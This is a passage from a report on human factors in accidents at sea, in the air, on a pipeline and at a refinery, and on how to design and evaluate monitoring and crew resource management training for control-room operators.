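Another procedure was adequate, but the crew did not follow it. The captain's standing orders required the bridge team to warn nearby ships by radio after a loss of steering, and the team never did. The tanker's master saw the destroyer turning and initially expected it to pass safely ahead of him. The NTSB concluded that without the warning, he lacked information he needed.

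The Navy and the NTSB assigned responsibility differently. The Navy attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" in conclusions reproduced in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), but it also found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to the deficient training and procedures. The NTSB's account is more convincing for the transfer of control, since sailors cannot follow steps that nobody has written down. The Navy's criticism of noncompliance is fairer when applied to the missing radio call and the captain's staffing of the bridge.

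The captain had to weigh staffing the bridge fully against the crew's need for rest. The Navy required a larger and more specialised team for narrow or crowded waters, and three of his officers had raised this with him. He scheduled that team for 6.00, forty minutes after the ship entered the traffic lane, so that the crew could rest. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported that he had not slept at all that night. Once the captain had accepted a smaller team, heavy traffic was the worst time to rearrange the controls, and the NTSB found that doing so had increased the risk.

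The equipment made the mistake easier. The steering was in a backup manual mode, which let one station take control alone. According to The Maritime Executive, the normal modes required two people to act before control was transferred. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It asked for written procedures for transferring control between all the bridge stations and for linking the throttles, and for training standards that require helmsmen to demonstrate every transfer. It also wanted crews to use the computer-assisted steering modes except in emergencies, designers to follow an established standard for ships' controls, and the Navy to adopt the rest rules that apply to merchant crews. The remaining recommendation covered radio use. In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would replace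 the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting the following summer. It also introduced watch schedules that let sailors sleep at the same time each day, and emphasized seamanship more in officers' training. Timed drills would be needed to establish whether crews now recover faster from a steering failure.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain on a rest break. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three recognised the stall, although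 the stall warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

The drill for unreliable airspeed is to set the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust to known values that keep it flying safely without a speed reading. The crew did not do this. FlightGlobal reports that the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, attributed the crash to this omission and the temporary loss of airspeed data. The BEA explained the co-pilot's excessive control movements by startle and emotional shock, and thought that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made the movements worse.

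The BEA also examined the assumption by designers and regulators that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that the crew suffered a "momentary but profound loss of comprehension", and that failing to control the flight path then made it impossible to understand the situation or find the planned solution. In terms of Rasmussen's three levels of control, the pilots needed skill to gain enough time to apply a rule. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flew the aircraft there.

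More repetitions of the same drill would not necessarily have helped. The BEA criticised existing exercises as repetitive and familiar to crews. It warned, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that planned responses cannot exclude a "fundamental surprise". A pilot who knows that a session covers unreliable airspeed practises responding to the problem but not recognising it. The BEA also found that the sudden workload had degraded communication between the pilots, so poor coordination was partly a result of the emergency and not only a cause of it.

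The BEA issued ten recommendations in July 2011, as Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) reported. Three covered training in manual handling and a clearer definition of the relief captain's role. Another was that regulators consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall. The final report of 2012 made 25 recommendations, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. They included training at the limits of the flight envelope, in high-altitude flight mechanics and in managing a crew during unexpected events. Since 2016, European rules have required airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets, and to cover startle and surprise in CRM courses.

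### Enbridge's pipeline at Marshall, 2010

At 5.58 pm on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, an oil pipeline split open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The pipeline, Line 6B, belonged to the Canadian company Enbridge. Its operators, in Edmonton, Alberta, did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes what they did over three shifts.

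The first operator had 29 years of experience and was requalifying after six months' leave, under a mentor who was equally experienced. Within five minutes of the rupture he received several low-pressure alarms and an alarm from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. The analyst in charge of that software told him that the cause was column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where liquid does not fill the pipe. The leak alarm then cleared, as it always does after a shutdown because no oil is moving, and the operator and his mentor stopped worrying. The pressure at the Marshall pump station stayed at zero for the next ten hours.

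The night shift took over between 8.00 and 8.30 pm. Enbridge required a spoken handover on specified subjects but no written record. The new operator said nobody had told him about the alarms. He did hear that he would have to restart the line in the morning with one pumping station out of service for an inspection. He therefore expected a difficult start with low pressure, so he had an innocent explanation for signs of a leak before he saw any. One of the shift leads said he had not heard about the alarm or the restart.

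The operator started the pumps at 4.04 am. The leak alarm returned within eight minutes, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. Under a rule Enbridge adopted after a large spill in 1991, the crew had to shut the line down if they could not restore the column of liquid within ten minutes. A colleague instead showed a shift lead a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, which he estimated would take 20 minutes. The operator kept pumping for almost an hour and told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal, at the far end of the line, that he had either drained the pipe or sprung a leak. The colleague replied, "Well, either way it'll be fun" (transcript in The Tyee, 2012). The operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, and Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. A shift lead had him stop at 5.03 am.

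At 6.35 the shift lead on duty phoned the on-call supervisor, who saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation, and told the crew to try again. The analyst had called the leak alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This argument was circular, because the crew used the diagnosis of column separation to dismiss the main evidence against it. The Sarnia operator objected to a second start, but the analyst dismissed his concern and the operator did not pursue it. The pumps ran from 7.20 to 7.52 with the same result. As his shift ended, the night operator said that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong".

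The operator who relieved him questioned the missing oil and went back through the recorded data. He found the sudden pressure drop at Marshall from the evening before and told his shift lead. At 10.16 am another shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager saw no need, since nobody had phoned Enbridge about a smell, and said he was happy for the crew to restart the line. Local residents had been reporting a smell to the emergency services for nearly 13 hours, but none of their calls had reached the company. At 11.17 a gas company employee rang the control room to say there was oil in the creek. The crew began closing valves within a minute.

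Detection and diagnosis took 17 hours and 19 minutes, and the first action took one minute. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. The crew could have prevented most of the damage without correctly diagnosing the rupture. If they had stopped each restart after ten minutes, the pumps would have run for a total of 20 minutes instead of about 90.

The Enbridge case matters to anyone who recommends trigger points, because the company had one and it failed for two reasons. The people it was supposed to restrain could extend it, using a document that nobody had approved. And after the crew shut the line down, they could restart it on the same theory, that there was a gap in the liquid. The 20-minute estimate was a good test of that theory, since a gap should close as the pipe fills. When the test failed, the crew repeated it. A better procedure would have stated beforehand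 how to respond to a failed test, such as by treating the line as ruptured until someone had inspected it.

The NTSB listed inadequate training of control-centre staff among the organisational failures that allowed the release to continue. Jacobs (2012), reporting for Michigan Radio, describes a control room where the experienced people tended to have only three or four years on the job, and the night operator fits that description. But inexperience alone does not explain the failure, because the first misreading came from a shift with two veterans. Operators had also grown used to harmless alarms. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that Line 6B had had three column separations in the previous year, and cites an estimate by Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety specialist, that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. Long experience of false alarms teaches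 an operator to discount alarms, as the theory of wicked environments predicts.

The NTSB attributed much of the failure to poor teamwork. Staff had given the analysts' interpretation more weight than reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure, and Enbridge had not trained them to work as a team. At least three people, in Edmonton and Sarnia, suspected a leak or questioned the data, but none of them could or would stop the restarts. The NTSB made 19 new recommendations, including six to Enbridge and eight to the US regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). It recommended that Enbridge train control-room staff as teams twice a year in recognising emergencies, and that PHMSA require team training similar to that used in other forms of transport.

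PHMSA adopted such a requirement in January 2017 and gave pipeline companies a year to comply. They must now hold team training and exercises for controllers and anyone else who would reasonably be expected to work with them in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. At Marshall that would have included the analysts, shift leads and on-call supervisor, and arguably the regional manager. The rule lets each company define who belongs to the group, so a company could still leave out someone whose advice turns out to matter.

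### BP-Husky Toledo refinery, 2022

The accident at the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, developed over about a day. On 20 September 2022, operators were dealing with an upset in a unit that treats naphtha, a flammable liquid. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, traces the trouble from a leak in that unit through instability in a crude oil tower to the overflow of two vessels further along, the second of which was a drum for mixing fuel gas. According to AIHA's *CSB* (2024), a news item from an association of occupational health specialists, decisions by the control board operators had caused naphtha to fill the drum, which normally held only vapour. Workers then drained it, and the naphtha formed a cloud that caught fire, killing two employees, who were brothers. The CSB's *U.S.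 Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) puts the property damage at about $597 million.

Chemistry World reports that more than 3,700 alarms went off in the 12 hours before the fire. That is about one every 12 seconds for the board operators as a group. The CSB found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their responses to critical alarms. Operators in this position have hours overall but only seconds for each new alarm, so training them to revise a diagnosis is of limited use if they have no uninterrupted time to do it.

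BP investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but did not introduce measures to stop it happening again. The CSB identified four safety issues: protection against overflowing vessels, the management of abnormal situations, alarm floods and learning from incidents. It criticized the refinery's reliance on people to prevent overflows. Written guidance for abnormal situations can help by specifying when a crew should stop trying to save production and shut a unit down, before the upset spreads to the next unit.

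The CSB addressed four of its seven recommendations to the Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the site, two to the American Petroleum Institute and one to the International Society of Automation. It has closed at least one. The CSB records that the company rewrote its alarm policy, now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and investigates whenever a control board exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. These measures would show whether floods are becoming rarer, but not whether operators handle the remaining ones better.

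### How much tempo explains

The five cases partly support the view that crews with little time fail on drilled actions, while crews with more time fail to revise a wrong diagnosis and to hand over what they know. The crews of the *McCain* and Flight 447 each had a short response available and did not use it. At Marshall, night staff started without the most important facts, and the theory of column separation was still accepted after a change of shift and two failed tests.

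The Patriot case fits less well, because the crew that shot down the Tornado promptly carried out its drilled action, which was wrong for the situation. Wrong diagnoses and handover problems also occurred outside the slow cases. The *McCain*'s trouble began when one sailor passed control of the throttles to another, and the crew thought that the steering had broken. Flight 447's pilots did not know that the plane had stalled, and when the captain returned to the cockpit, nobody could tell him what was happening.

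Tempo is a better guide to the remedy than to the error:

| Case | Time available | Action that would probably have limited the harm | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (Tornado) | About a minute | Holding fire briefly | Training that rewarded speed and trust |
| *John S. McCain* | About three minutes | Pressing the override button | The crew misunderstood the button |
| Air France 447 | About four minutes | Setting a known pitch and thrust | Startle, and little practice in high-altitude handling |
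| Enbridge | More than 17 hours | Stopping each restart after ten minutes and inspecting the line | An improvised exception, and no consequence for a failed test |
| BP-Husky Toledo | Hours, broken up by alarms | Shutting units down before the upset spread | Alarm floods and weak management of abnormal situations |

In the first four cases, the crew could have taken the useful action without a full diagnosis. Crews with little time would have had to act almost by reflex, and they needed training to do so. Enbridge's crew had plenty of time to read, and needed a limit that nobody on shift could waive. They also had repeated chances to recover, at two handovers, two failed restarts and a call to a supervisor. When a job is slow, procedures can require a fresh look at the raw data at points like these, preferably by someone who did not make the original diagnosis. The Monday operator at Marshall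 did this on his own initiative and found the pressure drop within about an hour.

### Limits of case reports

Five accidents are too few to establish any of this firmly. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important signals stand out. A reader of the Marshall report notices every mention of a leak, but the night operator also had a line with a recent history of vapour gaps, a pumping station out of service and an expert telling him that the alarm was false. His remark that the line might be leaking sounds damning now, but he may have made similar remarks on nights when nothing was wrong.

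The lack of figures for uneventful shifts also makes individual causes hard to weigh. The NTSB found that Enbridge's staff had come to accept departures from the ten-minute rule. If crews often ran over the limit and the column filled normally, breaking the rule may have added little to the risk. The average of 4.9 hours' sleep on the *McCain* is plainly too little, but without figures from other destroyers nobody can say how much it contributed to the accident. Statements that a different action would have prevented an accident are also judgements. The statement about the *McCain*'s button is stronger than most, because investigators knew what the button did and how long the crew had to act.

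Some findings only restate the problem. The Navy listed "loss of situational awareness" among the causes of the collision. Such a finding becomes useful when investigators explain why the crew lost awareness, for instance because a display did not make clear which station controlled the steering.

Young and Steel, two investigators at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), argue in *Non-technical skills in rail accidents* that the label "non-technical skills" has become too broad. They think that communication, decision making and teamwork matter to safety and can be improved with practice. But British rail organisations now also include conscientiousness, which Young and Steel regard as a trait to look for when hiring, and workload management, which they would handle by redesigning the task. They worry that a course becomes a "quick win" in place of harder changes to equipment,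 and that sending someone on it becomes a form of blame.

Successes are as open to interpretation as failures. People credit crew coordination for the safe ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009, but the captain was also very experienced, and one case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Two investigations by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) show the limits of training as a remedy. In 2015 a driver took a train too fast through Fletton Junction, near Peterborough. He had already attended a course in non-technical skills after a similar incident, which his employer had put down to a momentary loss of concentration. Neither he nor his manager had appreciated how his personal problems were affecting his driving. In 2014, near Hest Bank in Lancashire, a lookout who had been watching for nearly two hours failed to warn a group of track workers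 about an approaching train. The rail company introduced training to help lookouts stay alert, but the RAIB considered that no course could remove the limits on human vigilance, and it directed its recommendations at the design of the task and the equipment.

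## What a course in monitoring and non-technical skills contains

If no course can keep people alert for hours at a stretch, a useful one has to teach something else. Mumaw and colleagues argue that it should teach people to understand what they are watching. They describe monitoring as sense-making and contrast it with scanning, which means moving one's eyes over the instruments in a set pattern.

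### Monitoring as sense-making

Sense-making is a cycle. A supervisor notices a gap in her situation model, such as a value she has not checked lately or a reading that does not fit. She works out which reading would fill the gap, where to find it and roughly what it should be. Then she looks, updates her situation model and decides whether to act. If she acts, she also forms a new expectation of what should change. Alarms and colleagues sometimes give her information she did not ask for, but she makes many of her checks to answer a question of her own.

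People supervising an automated system can miss a fault if they anticipate only part of what the system should do. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Monitoring Matters* (2013) describes a Boeing 737 approaching Bournemouth in 2007. The crew selected a lower speed, and the autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced the engines to idle and then disconnected. Nobody noticed the flashing warning light. The crew expected the speed to fall, but they also needed to expect it to level off at the speed they had selected. By the time the captain noticed, it was 10 knots below that. He abandoned the landing, but the nose rose to 44 degrees and the aircraft stalled before the crew regained control.

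Skilled pilots also look ahead. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten of them about difficult situations, such as when air traffic control keeps an aircraft at 31,000 feet although it must cross a point on its route at or below 16,000. By a common rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so this one must start descending at least 45 miles before the point. The pilots track how far they are from the latest place they can start down, and plan what to tell the controller if they get there without permission to descend.

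Researchers have tracked pilots' eyes for more than 60 years, but Mumaw and colleagues found no study that identified an expert scan pattern for a whole flight deck. Some patterns do exist among the core instruments. When Haslbeck and Zhang recorded 48 airline pilots flying an approach by hand, almost 60% kept looking back at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, while about 30% moved their eyes around the instruments in a circle or triangle. Findings conflict on where the best pilots look. Lefrancois and colleagues studied 20 Airbus pilots flying by hand and found that the four most accurate spent more time on the attitude indicator than the others did. Reynal and colleagues found the opposite among ten Boeing pilots using the autopilot, so the best place to look may depend on the task.

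People can look at a display without understanding it. In an experiment from 2000, Mumaw and colleagues put 20 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and changed the displayed autopilot mode to one that was wrong for that phase of flight. The pilots looked at the wrong mode on 31 occasions but called it out as an error only once. They may not have taken it in, or may not have known enough about the modes to see that it was wrong. A course that taught them only where to look would not have solved either problem.

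Mumaw and colleagues therefore advise against training people in scan patterns or vigilance. They recommend teaching pilots how their systems behave, how to recognise threats and how to move other tasks out of busy periods. They doubt that training can much improve the ability to switch attention at the right moment, but suggest aids such as telling a colleague before starting a long task. Some pilots make it a rule to give up on a computer entry after three failed attempts. This advice rests more on theory than on trials, since Mumaw and colleagues knew of no studies of training people to build a situation model.

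### Seven ways that monitoring fails

Mumaw and colleagues sort monitoring failures by their effect on the flight. The control-room equivalents in this table are illustrations:

| Failure | Example from aviation | Control-room equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing that loss of control is near | Turkish Airlines 1951: speed fell far below the approach speed while the crew dealt with a checklist | Pressure nears its limit while the crew deals with another fault |
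| Missing a target | Crossing a point on the route too high | A batch falls behind its planned temperatures |
| Wrong state or configuration | Spanair 5022: the crew ran the checklist but did not see that the flaps were wrongly set | A controller is still in manual after maintenance |
| Missing a change in the surroundings | Not noticing on the radio that controllers are slowing other arrivals | Another unit changes the feed |
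| Losing track of what colleagues are doing | Eastern 401: all three crew members worked on a landing-gear problem while the aircraft descended | Both operators work on the same fault |
| Not calling out a deviation | Asiana 214: the monitoring pilot did not speak up in time | An operator sees an odd reading and says nothing |
| Not intervening when nobody corrects a deviation | The flying pilot does not respond to a warning, and the monitoring pilot leaves it there | An operator voices a doubt, and the crew carries on |

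Mumaw and colleagues give the last two less weight because their review concentrates on how pilots become aware of a problem. A control-room course should probably give them more weight, because on United 173 and at Marshall, people noticed or suspected the problem but did not manage to change what the crew was doing.

### Five types of monitoring

The Civil Aviation Authority divides monitoring into five types:

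- Passive monitoring means keeping an eye on things, for example by regularly looking over the instruments for attitude, power and position.
- Active monitoring means checking something and reporting it, such as calling out the speeds during take-off.
- Periodic monitoring means checking at set intervals, for example going over the aircraft's systems every 20 minutes in cruise.
- Mutual monitoring means that one person acts and another checks, as when one pilot changes an altimeter setting and the other verifies it.
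- Predictive monitoring means judging where things are heading, such as whether the present rate of descent will bring the aircraft to the right height.

The Civil Aviation Authority expects pilots to improve at the first four types of monitoring mainly by following standard procedures, with practice and feedback. It considers flying by hand the best way to develop predictive monitoring. The types overlap (checks of the autopilot mode appear under three of them), so they are more useful for finding gaps in a course than for grading people. For example, if a control room's procedures consist of hourly readings and alarm responses, they include periodic and active monitoring but don't require predictive monitoring.

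### Skill categories and behavioural markers

The usual skill categories range from situation awareness to managing stress and fatigue, and the Energy Institute advises employers to adapt the list to the job. Specialists disagree about the stress and fatigue category, according to França, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), whose study of oil and gas operators, *Analyzing non-technical skills in the sharp end of facilities/utilities operations*, leaves it out.

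Instructors rate these skills with behavioural markers, which are observable actions that indicate good or poor performance. The Civil Aviation Authority derived its markers for monitoring by watching airline crews in assessment sessions. It groups them under situation awareness, workload management, communication, and a combined heading for leadership, teamwork and briefings. Under workload management, for instance, a pilot shows good performance by realising he has stopped monitoring and telling his colleague, and poor performance by becoming fixated on one display.

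An employer still has to turn such descriptions into grades. A scale for one marker, reporting a deviation from the plan, might look like this in a control room:

| Grade | What the rater observes |
|---|---|
| 4 | The operator says beforehand what reading to expect, and reports the deviation before it reaches the agreed limit |
| 3 | The operator reports the deviation at the limit, giving both the reading and the limit |
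| 2 | The operator reports it late, or so vaguely that nobody responds |
| 1 | The operator does not report it before the alarm |

Some of the Civil Aviation Authority's markers fit badly with the research on attention. Instructors use one to credit pilots for sustained concentration and another to mark them down for losing vigilance when little is happening. They may therefore be grading pilots on a limitation that training cannot remove.

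### Whether raters agree

The main weakness of this kind of assessment is that two raters may grade the same performance differently. Much of monitoring is invisible, so an operator who checks a reading, finds it normal and says nothing looks the same as one who never checked. Raters therefore have to rely on what people say, which can mislead them. Mumaw and colleagues describe an experiment in which Björklund and colleagues tracked the eyes of six airline crews over 12 simulated flights. The pilots called out 146 changes of autopilot mode, and a rater who counted call-outs would have given them full credit. In 114 of those cases, however, the caller had not yet looked at the display that confirms the change.

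High agreement between raters can also be an illusion when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two instructors watch the same 100 sessions and each fails ten. If they had picked their ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 sessions (81 passes and one fail). Suppose they actually agree on 84. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

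A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although these instructors agree 84% of the time, they both fail only two people, and another 16 fail with one instructor but pass with the other.

Employers can check for this by having instructors grade the same recorded sessions separately and then compare their grades. Grades that refer to a reading or a time, as in the scale above, leave less room for opinion than words such as "calm and concise" in the Civil Aviation Authority's markers. It also suggests objective measures, such as reaction time and error rate, which a simulator can record. Until instructors' grades agree closely, employers should use them for coaching and not to decide who keeps a licence.

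### The training cycle

Mumaw and colleagues recommend short cycles of four steps, all designed around one learning goal. In the first step, the instructor teaches the concepts, including how the system behaves, useful rules of thumb and how monitoring works. Trainees who practise only procedures or a few standard cases tend to cope badly with anything else.

A briefing then introduces the exercise. Early in the course, the instructor points out which indications will matter, but later the trainees have to decide this for themselves.

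The third step is a simulation, which must run at the pace of the real work. An expensive simulator is not always necessary, since researchers have often found benefits from simple ones.

In the debrief, the instructor should focus on how trainees reached their decisions, because a good outcome may have been luck. Correcting trainees during the exercise improves their performance faster, but Mumaw and colleagues expect them to apply the lesson more widely if the instructor waits until the end. Trainees can supply much of the feedback themselves. A second cycle presents the same principle in a different situation, which helps them recognise it when the details change.

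### A monitoring briefing

The pilots whom Mumaw and colleagues interviewed could explain how they thought about the flight path, but they often did not share this with each other in the cockpit. Mumaw and colleagues propose a short briefing with five items. The table summarises their example, a descent, next to a version for a chemical reactor:

| Item | Descending aircraft | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
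| Objective | Cross the next point at or below 17,000 feet and at 260 knots | Hold the reactor at 80°C for the next two hours |
| Threats | A late start to the descent and an unexpected tailwind | Deposits on the cooling surfaces, which caused trouble last month |
| Indications to watch | Height above the planned path, and how fast the speed is falling | Opening of the cooling valve, water flow and water temperature |
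| Expected behaviour | Lose height first, then slow down; the autopilot soon returns to its path-following mode | Valve between 36% and 44% open |
| Trigger points | Speak up if that mode has not returned 15 miles before the point | Speak up at 50%; cut the feed at 70% |

The listener then repeats the plan in her own words, which shows whether they both understand it the same way. The trigger points also make it easier for junior colleagues to speak up, because the senior colleague has already asked them to. Teams can practise the briefing without a simulator.

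Teams should choose triggers that are certain to occur. The Civil Aviation Authority gives the example of a crew that starts its approach checklist when air traffic control sends the local air pressure. If the controller never sends it, the crew may skip the checklist, including the item that reminds them to set their altimeters.

### One session for a control-room team

The following exercise applies the cycle to a board operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor. An automatic controller keeps their reactor at 80°C by adjusting a cooling-water valve, which is normally about 40% open. Ten minutes into the exercise, deposits begin to build up on the cooling surfaces. The controller compensates by opening the valve one percentage point a minute, so the temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open at minute 70. The temperature then rises by half a degree a minute and reaches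 85°C at minute 80, which sets off an alarm.

The instructor works out the trigger points from these times. Cutting the feed takes ten minutes to have an effect, so the team has to do it by minute 60, when the valve is 90% open. Allowing 20 minutes for diagnosis and delay moves the limit to minute 40, when the valve is 70% open. The limit for speaking up is 50% open, which is well outside the valve's normal variation. The valve reaches this limit at minute 20.

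The instructor starts with the concepts. A steady temperature shows only that the controller is managing to compensate, so the team also has to watch how far it has opened the cooling-water valve. They learn to distinguish three reasons the valve might open further. The heat removed by the water is proportional to its flow times its temperature rise. If the flow has gone up by a quarter and the temperature rise has dropped from 10 degrees to 8, the water is removing the same heat as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the reaction is normal and the cooling surfaces may be at fault. If the rise is still 10 degrees, the reaction is producing a quarter more heat. If a second thermometer shows that the reactor is colder than 80°C, the controller's sensor is probably reading high.

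The board operator gives the five-item briefing, the others repeat it, and the simulation begins. It runs at normal speed, because speeding it up would make the valve's movement easy to notice. At minute 15 the supervisor gets a phone call and someone asks the second operator for production figures, which tests whether anyone keeps watching the reactor.

At minute 35 the instructor freezes the simulator. The Civil Aviation Authority recommends doing this after a fault has developed but while the crew can still recover. Each person separately writes down what led to this situation, what has failed, how that affects the process and what to do next. The instructor does not correct them yet, but checks whether their answers agree. The exercise then continues until the team cuts the feed or the alarm sounds. The instructor should also freeze some runs without a fault, or trainees will learn that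 a freeze means a fault.

The debrief goes through the run in order, with the recorded trends on screen:

- What valve opening did you expect at minute 20, and what was it?
- When did you first suspect a problem, and whom did you tell?
- Which causes did you consider, and which reading ruled each one out?
- Who was watching the reactor during the phone call, and did the others know?
- What did you decide at 50% and at 70%, and would you change either limit?
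- Would you have noticed the valve if the briefing had not mentioned it?

In the second cycle, the fault is in another part of the plant and the briefing gives no hints. In a third, the valve opens because someone has increased the feed, and the right decision is to leave the controller alone. Without fault-free runs, the team may learn to treat every valve movement as a fault.

### When the tempo is fast or feedback is absent

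If the cooling valve sticks shut and the reactor overheats in two minutes, the team has no time to calculate heat. The briefing covers only the trigger point, the action and the name of the person who takes it, who must be able to act without anyone's permission. The instructor can fit ten runs into half an hour, starting the fault at unpredictable moments. A few runs should contain a misleading cue, because otherwise trainees may learn to react to everything, as the Patriot crews did. The debrief comes after a block of runs and gives separate times for detection, diagnosis and action, because the total time does not show which step needs practice.

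Some supervisors, such as people who review documents or transactions, rarely learn whether they were right. Their instructor can replace the simulator with past cases whose outcomes are known. Before hearing each outcome, trainees write down their decision, their reasons and how confident they are. The cases should include missed faults, needless interventions and wrong advice from an automated aid. If nobody knows the true outcome, the instructor can only compare trainees' decisions with those of experienced colleagues, who may all be making the same mistake.

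### What regulators and industry bodies ask for

The Energy Institute's 2014 guidance explains how to set up a programme, from identifying the skills each role needs to evaluating the course, but leaves the content to employers. It reported that few energy companies had adopted CRM and that railways were only beginning to. França and colleagues note that the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers has also set out CRM practices for crews working on wells. British rail organisations now have their own skills list, which Young and Steel consider too broad. The Civil Aviation Authority offers its methods only as guidance.

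The FAA is more specific about monitoring. Its advisory circular 120-71B (2017), which Mumaw and colleagues quote, makes the monitoring pilot responsible for watching the current and projected flight path at all times, calling out deviations and intervening if necessary. It recommends that pilots learn to recognise when a colleague has stopped flying or monitoring adequately, learn to identify the phases of flight in which deviations are most likely, and practise intervening with increasing assertiveness. It also recommends testing whether pilots can predict what the automation will do next and explain why. The FAA's 2022 circular on flight path management, 120-123, also covers monitoring.

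One item in the 2017 circular calls for airlines to train pilots to switch between tasks "so that flightpath vigilance is always maintained". If Mumaw and colleagues are right about attention, no individual pilot can stay that vigilant for a whole flight. A crew can come closer by arranging its work so that one of the two pilots is always free to watch the flight path.

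## Trials of monitoring and non-technical skills training

Evaluators of crew resource management (CRM) courses mostly ask trainees what they thought of the training. Beaubien and Baker (2002), in *Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training*, noted that only a few evaluators had also tested attitudes or knowledge at the end of a course. Pilots generally liked the training and learned from it, but many of the studies covered very few people or a single airline, or had weak designs. These studies measured only the first two of Kirkpatrick's four levels, reaction and learning, and not behaviour at work or results for the organisation.

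Beaubien and Baker then ran a much larger survey. According to Psych Safety's summary, they approached 30,752 pilots at 24 of the 30 largest US airlines, got 10,166 usable responses and compared CRM built into other training with CRM taught as a separate course. Psych Safety cites the survey as evidence that how an airline delivers CRM matters as much as whether it does so at all. However, the survey collected opinions about training, and two-thirds of the pilots approached gave no usable response.

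Reviewers have found some stronger evidence. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Methods used to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Flightcrew CRM Training* (2003) covers 48 independent studies, 23 from civil aviation and 17 from the armed forces. Salas and colleagues reviewed 57 studies in 2001. Mumaw and colleagues found that 15 of the courses in that review aimed to improve situation awareness, and that evaluators had measured performance on the job or results for the organisation for ten of them. Courses that included briefing and planning improved performance in several of these evaluations. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in a meta-analysis and found large average effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

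Pooling studies gives a steadier estimate but doesn't remove a bias they share. One weak design compares crews before and after a course. In *Cockpit Resource Management*, a thesis on airline crews, Clothier reported that crews were more effective after CRM training. This kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the course from the effects of other changes at the airline over the same period, so trials with a comparison group are more informative.

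### Advanced CRM

Mumaw and colleagues consider a trial by Holt, Boehm-Davis and Hansberger (2001) the best evidence that training can improve awareness across a whole fleet. The programme, Advanced CRM, turned general advice into a sequence of steps: brief, discuss, advocate and resolve. During the briefing, for example, pilots made a monitoring plan that included what they expected to say to each other. The researchers and a regional airline added the steps to the airline's existing procedures and cockpit manuals, so that pilots came across each step when they needed it during a flight.

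One fleet trained in the new procedures in addition to its ordinary CRM course and used them for a year, while another fleet took only the ordinary course. Examiners then graded crews on simulated flights with unexpected problems and on checks during normal flights. The first fleet did better on several items. Mumaw and colleagues count this as a result for the organisation because the gain appeared in fleet-wide scores. It seems closer to a result about crew behaviour, since those scores combine examiners' grades of individual crews and do not count accidents or incidents.

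Fleets can also differ for reasons other than training. Clothier found that some fleets' crews worked more effectively than others, apparently in part because some aircraft were more advanced. The examiners would probably also have recognised the new procedures when they heard crews using them.

The follow-up at a major airline helps separate the effect of the procedures from that of the training. It compared ordinary CRM with two versions of Advanced CRM, all within the airline's usual three-day recurrent training. The integrated version again made the steps part of the operating procedures, while the separate version taught crews the same steps without changing their procedures. The integrated version had some advantage over ordinary CRM, and the separate version did worst.

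A likely explanation is that the separate sequence gave crews something extra to remember at busy times without telling them when to use it. No group received the new procedures without the training, so the trial can't show how much the procedures would have achieved alone. It does suggest that a control room should put its monitoring briefing into the start-up procedure, at the step where the operator sets the target temperatures, rather than rely on operators to remember it from a course.

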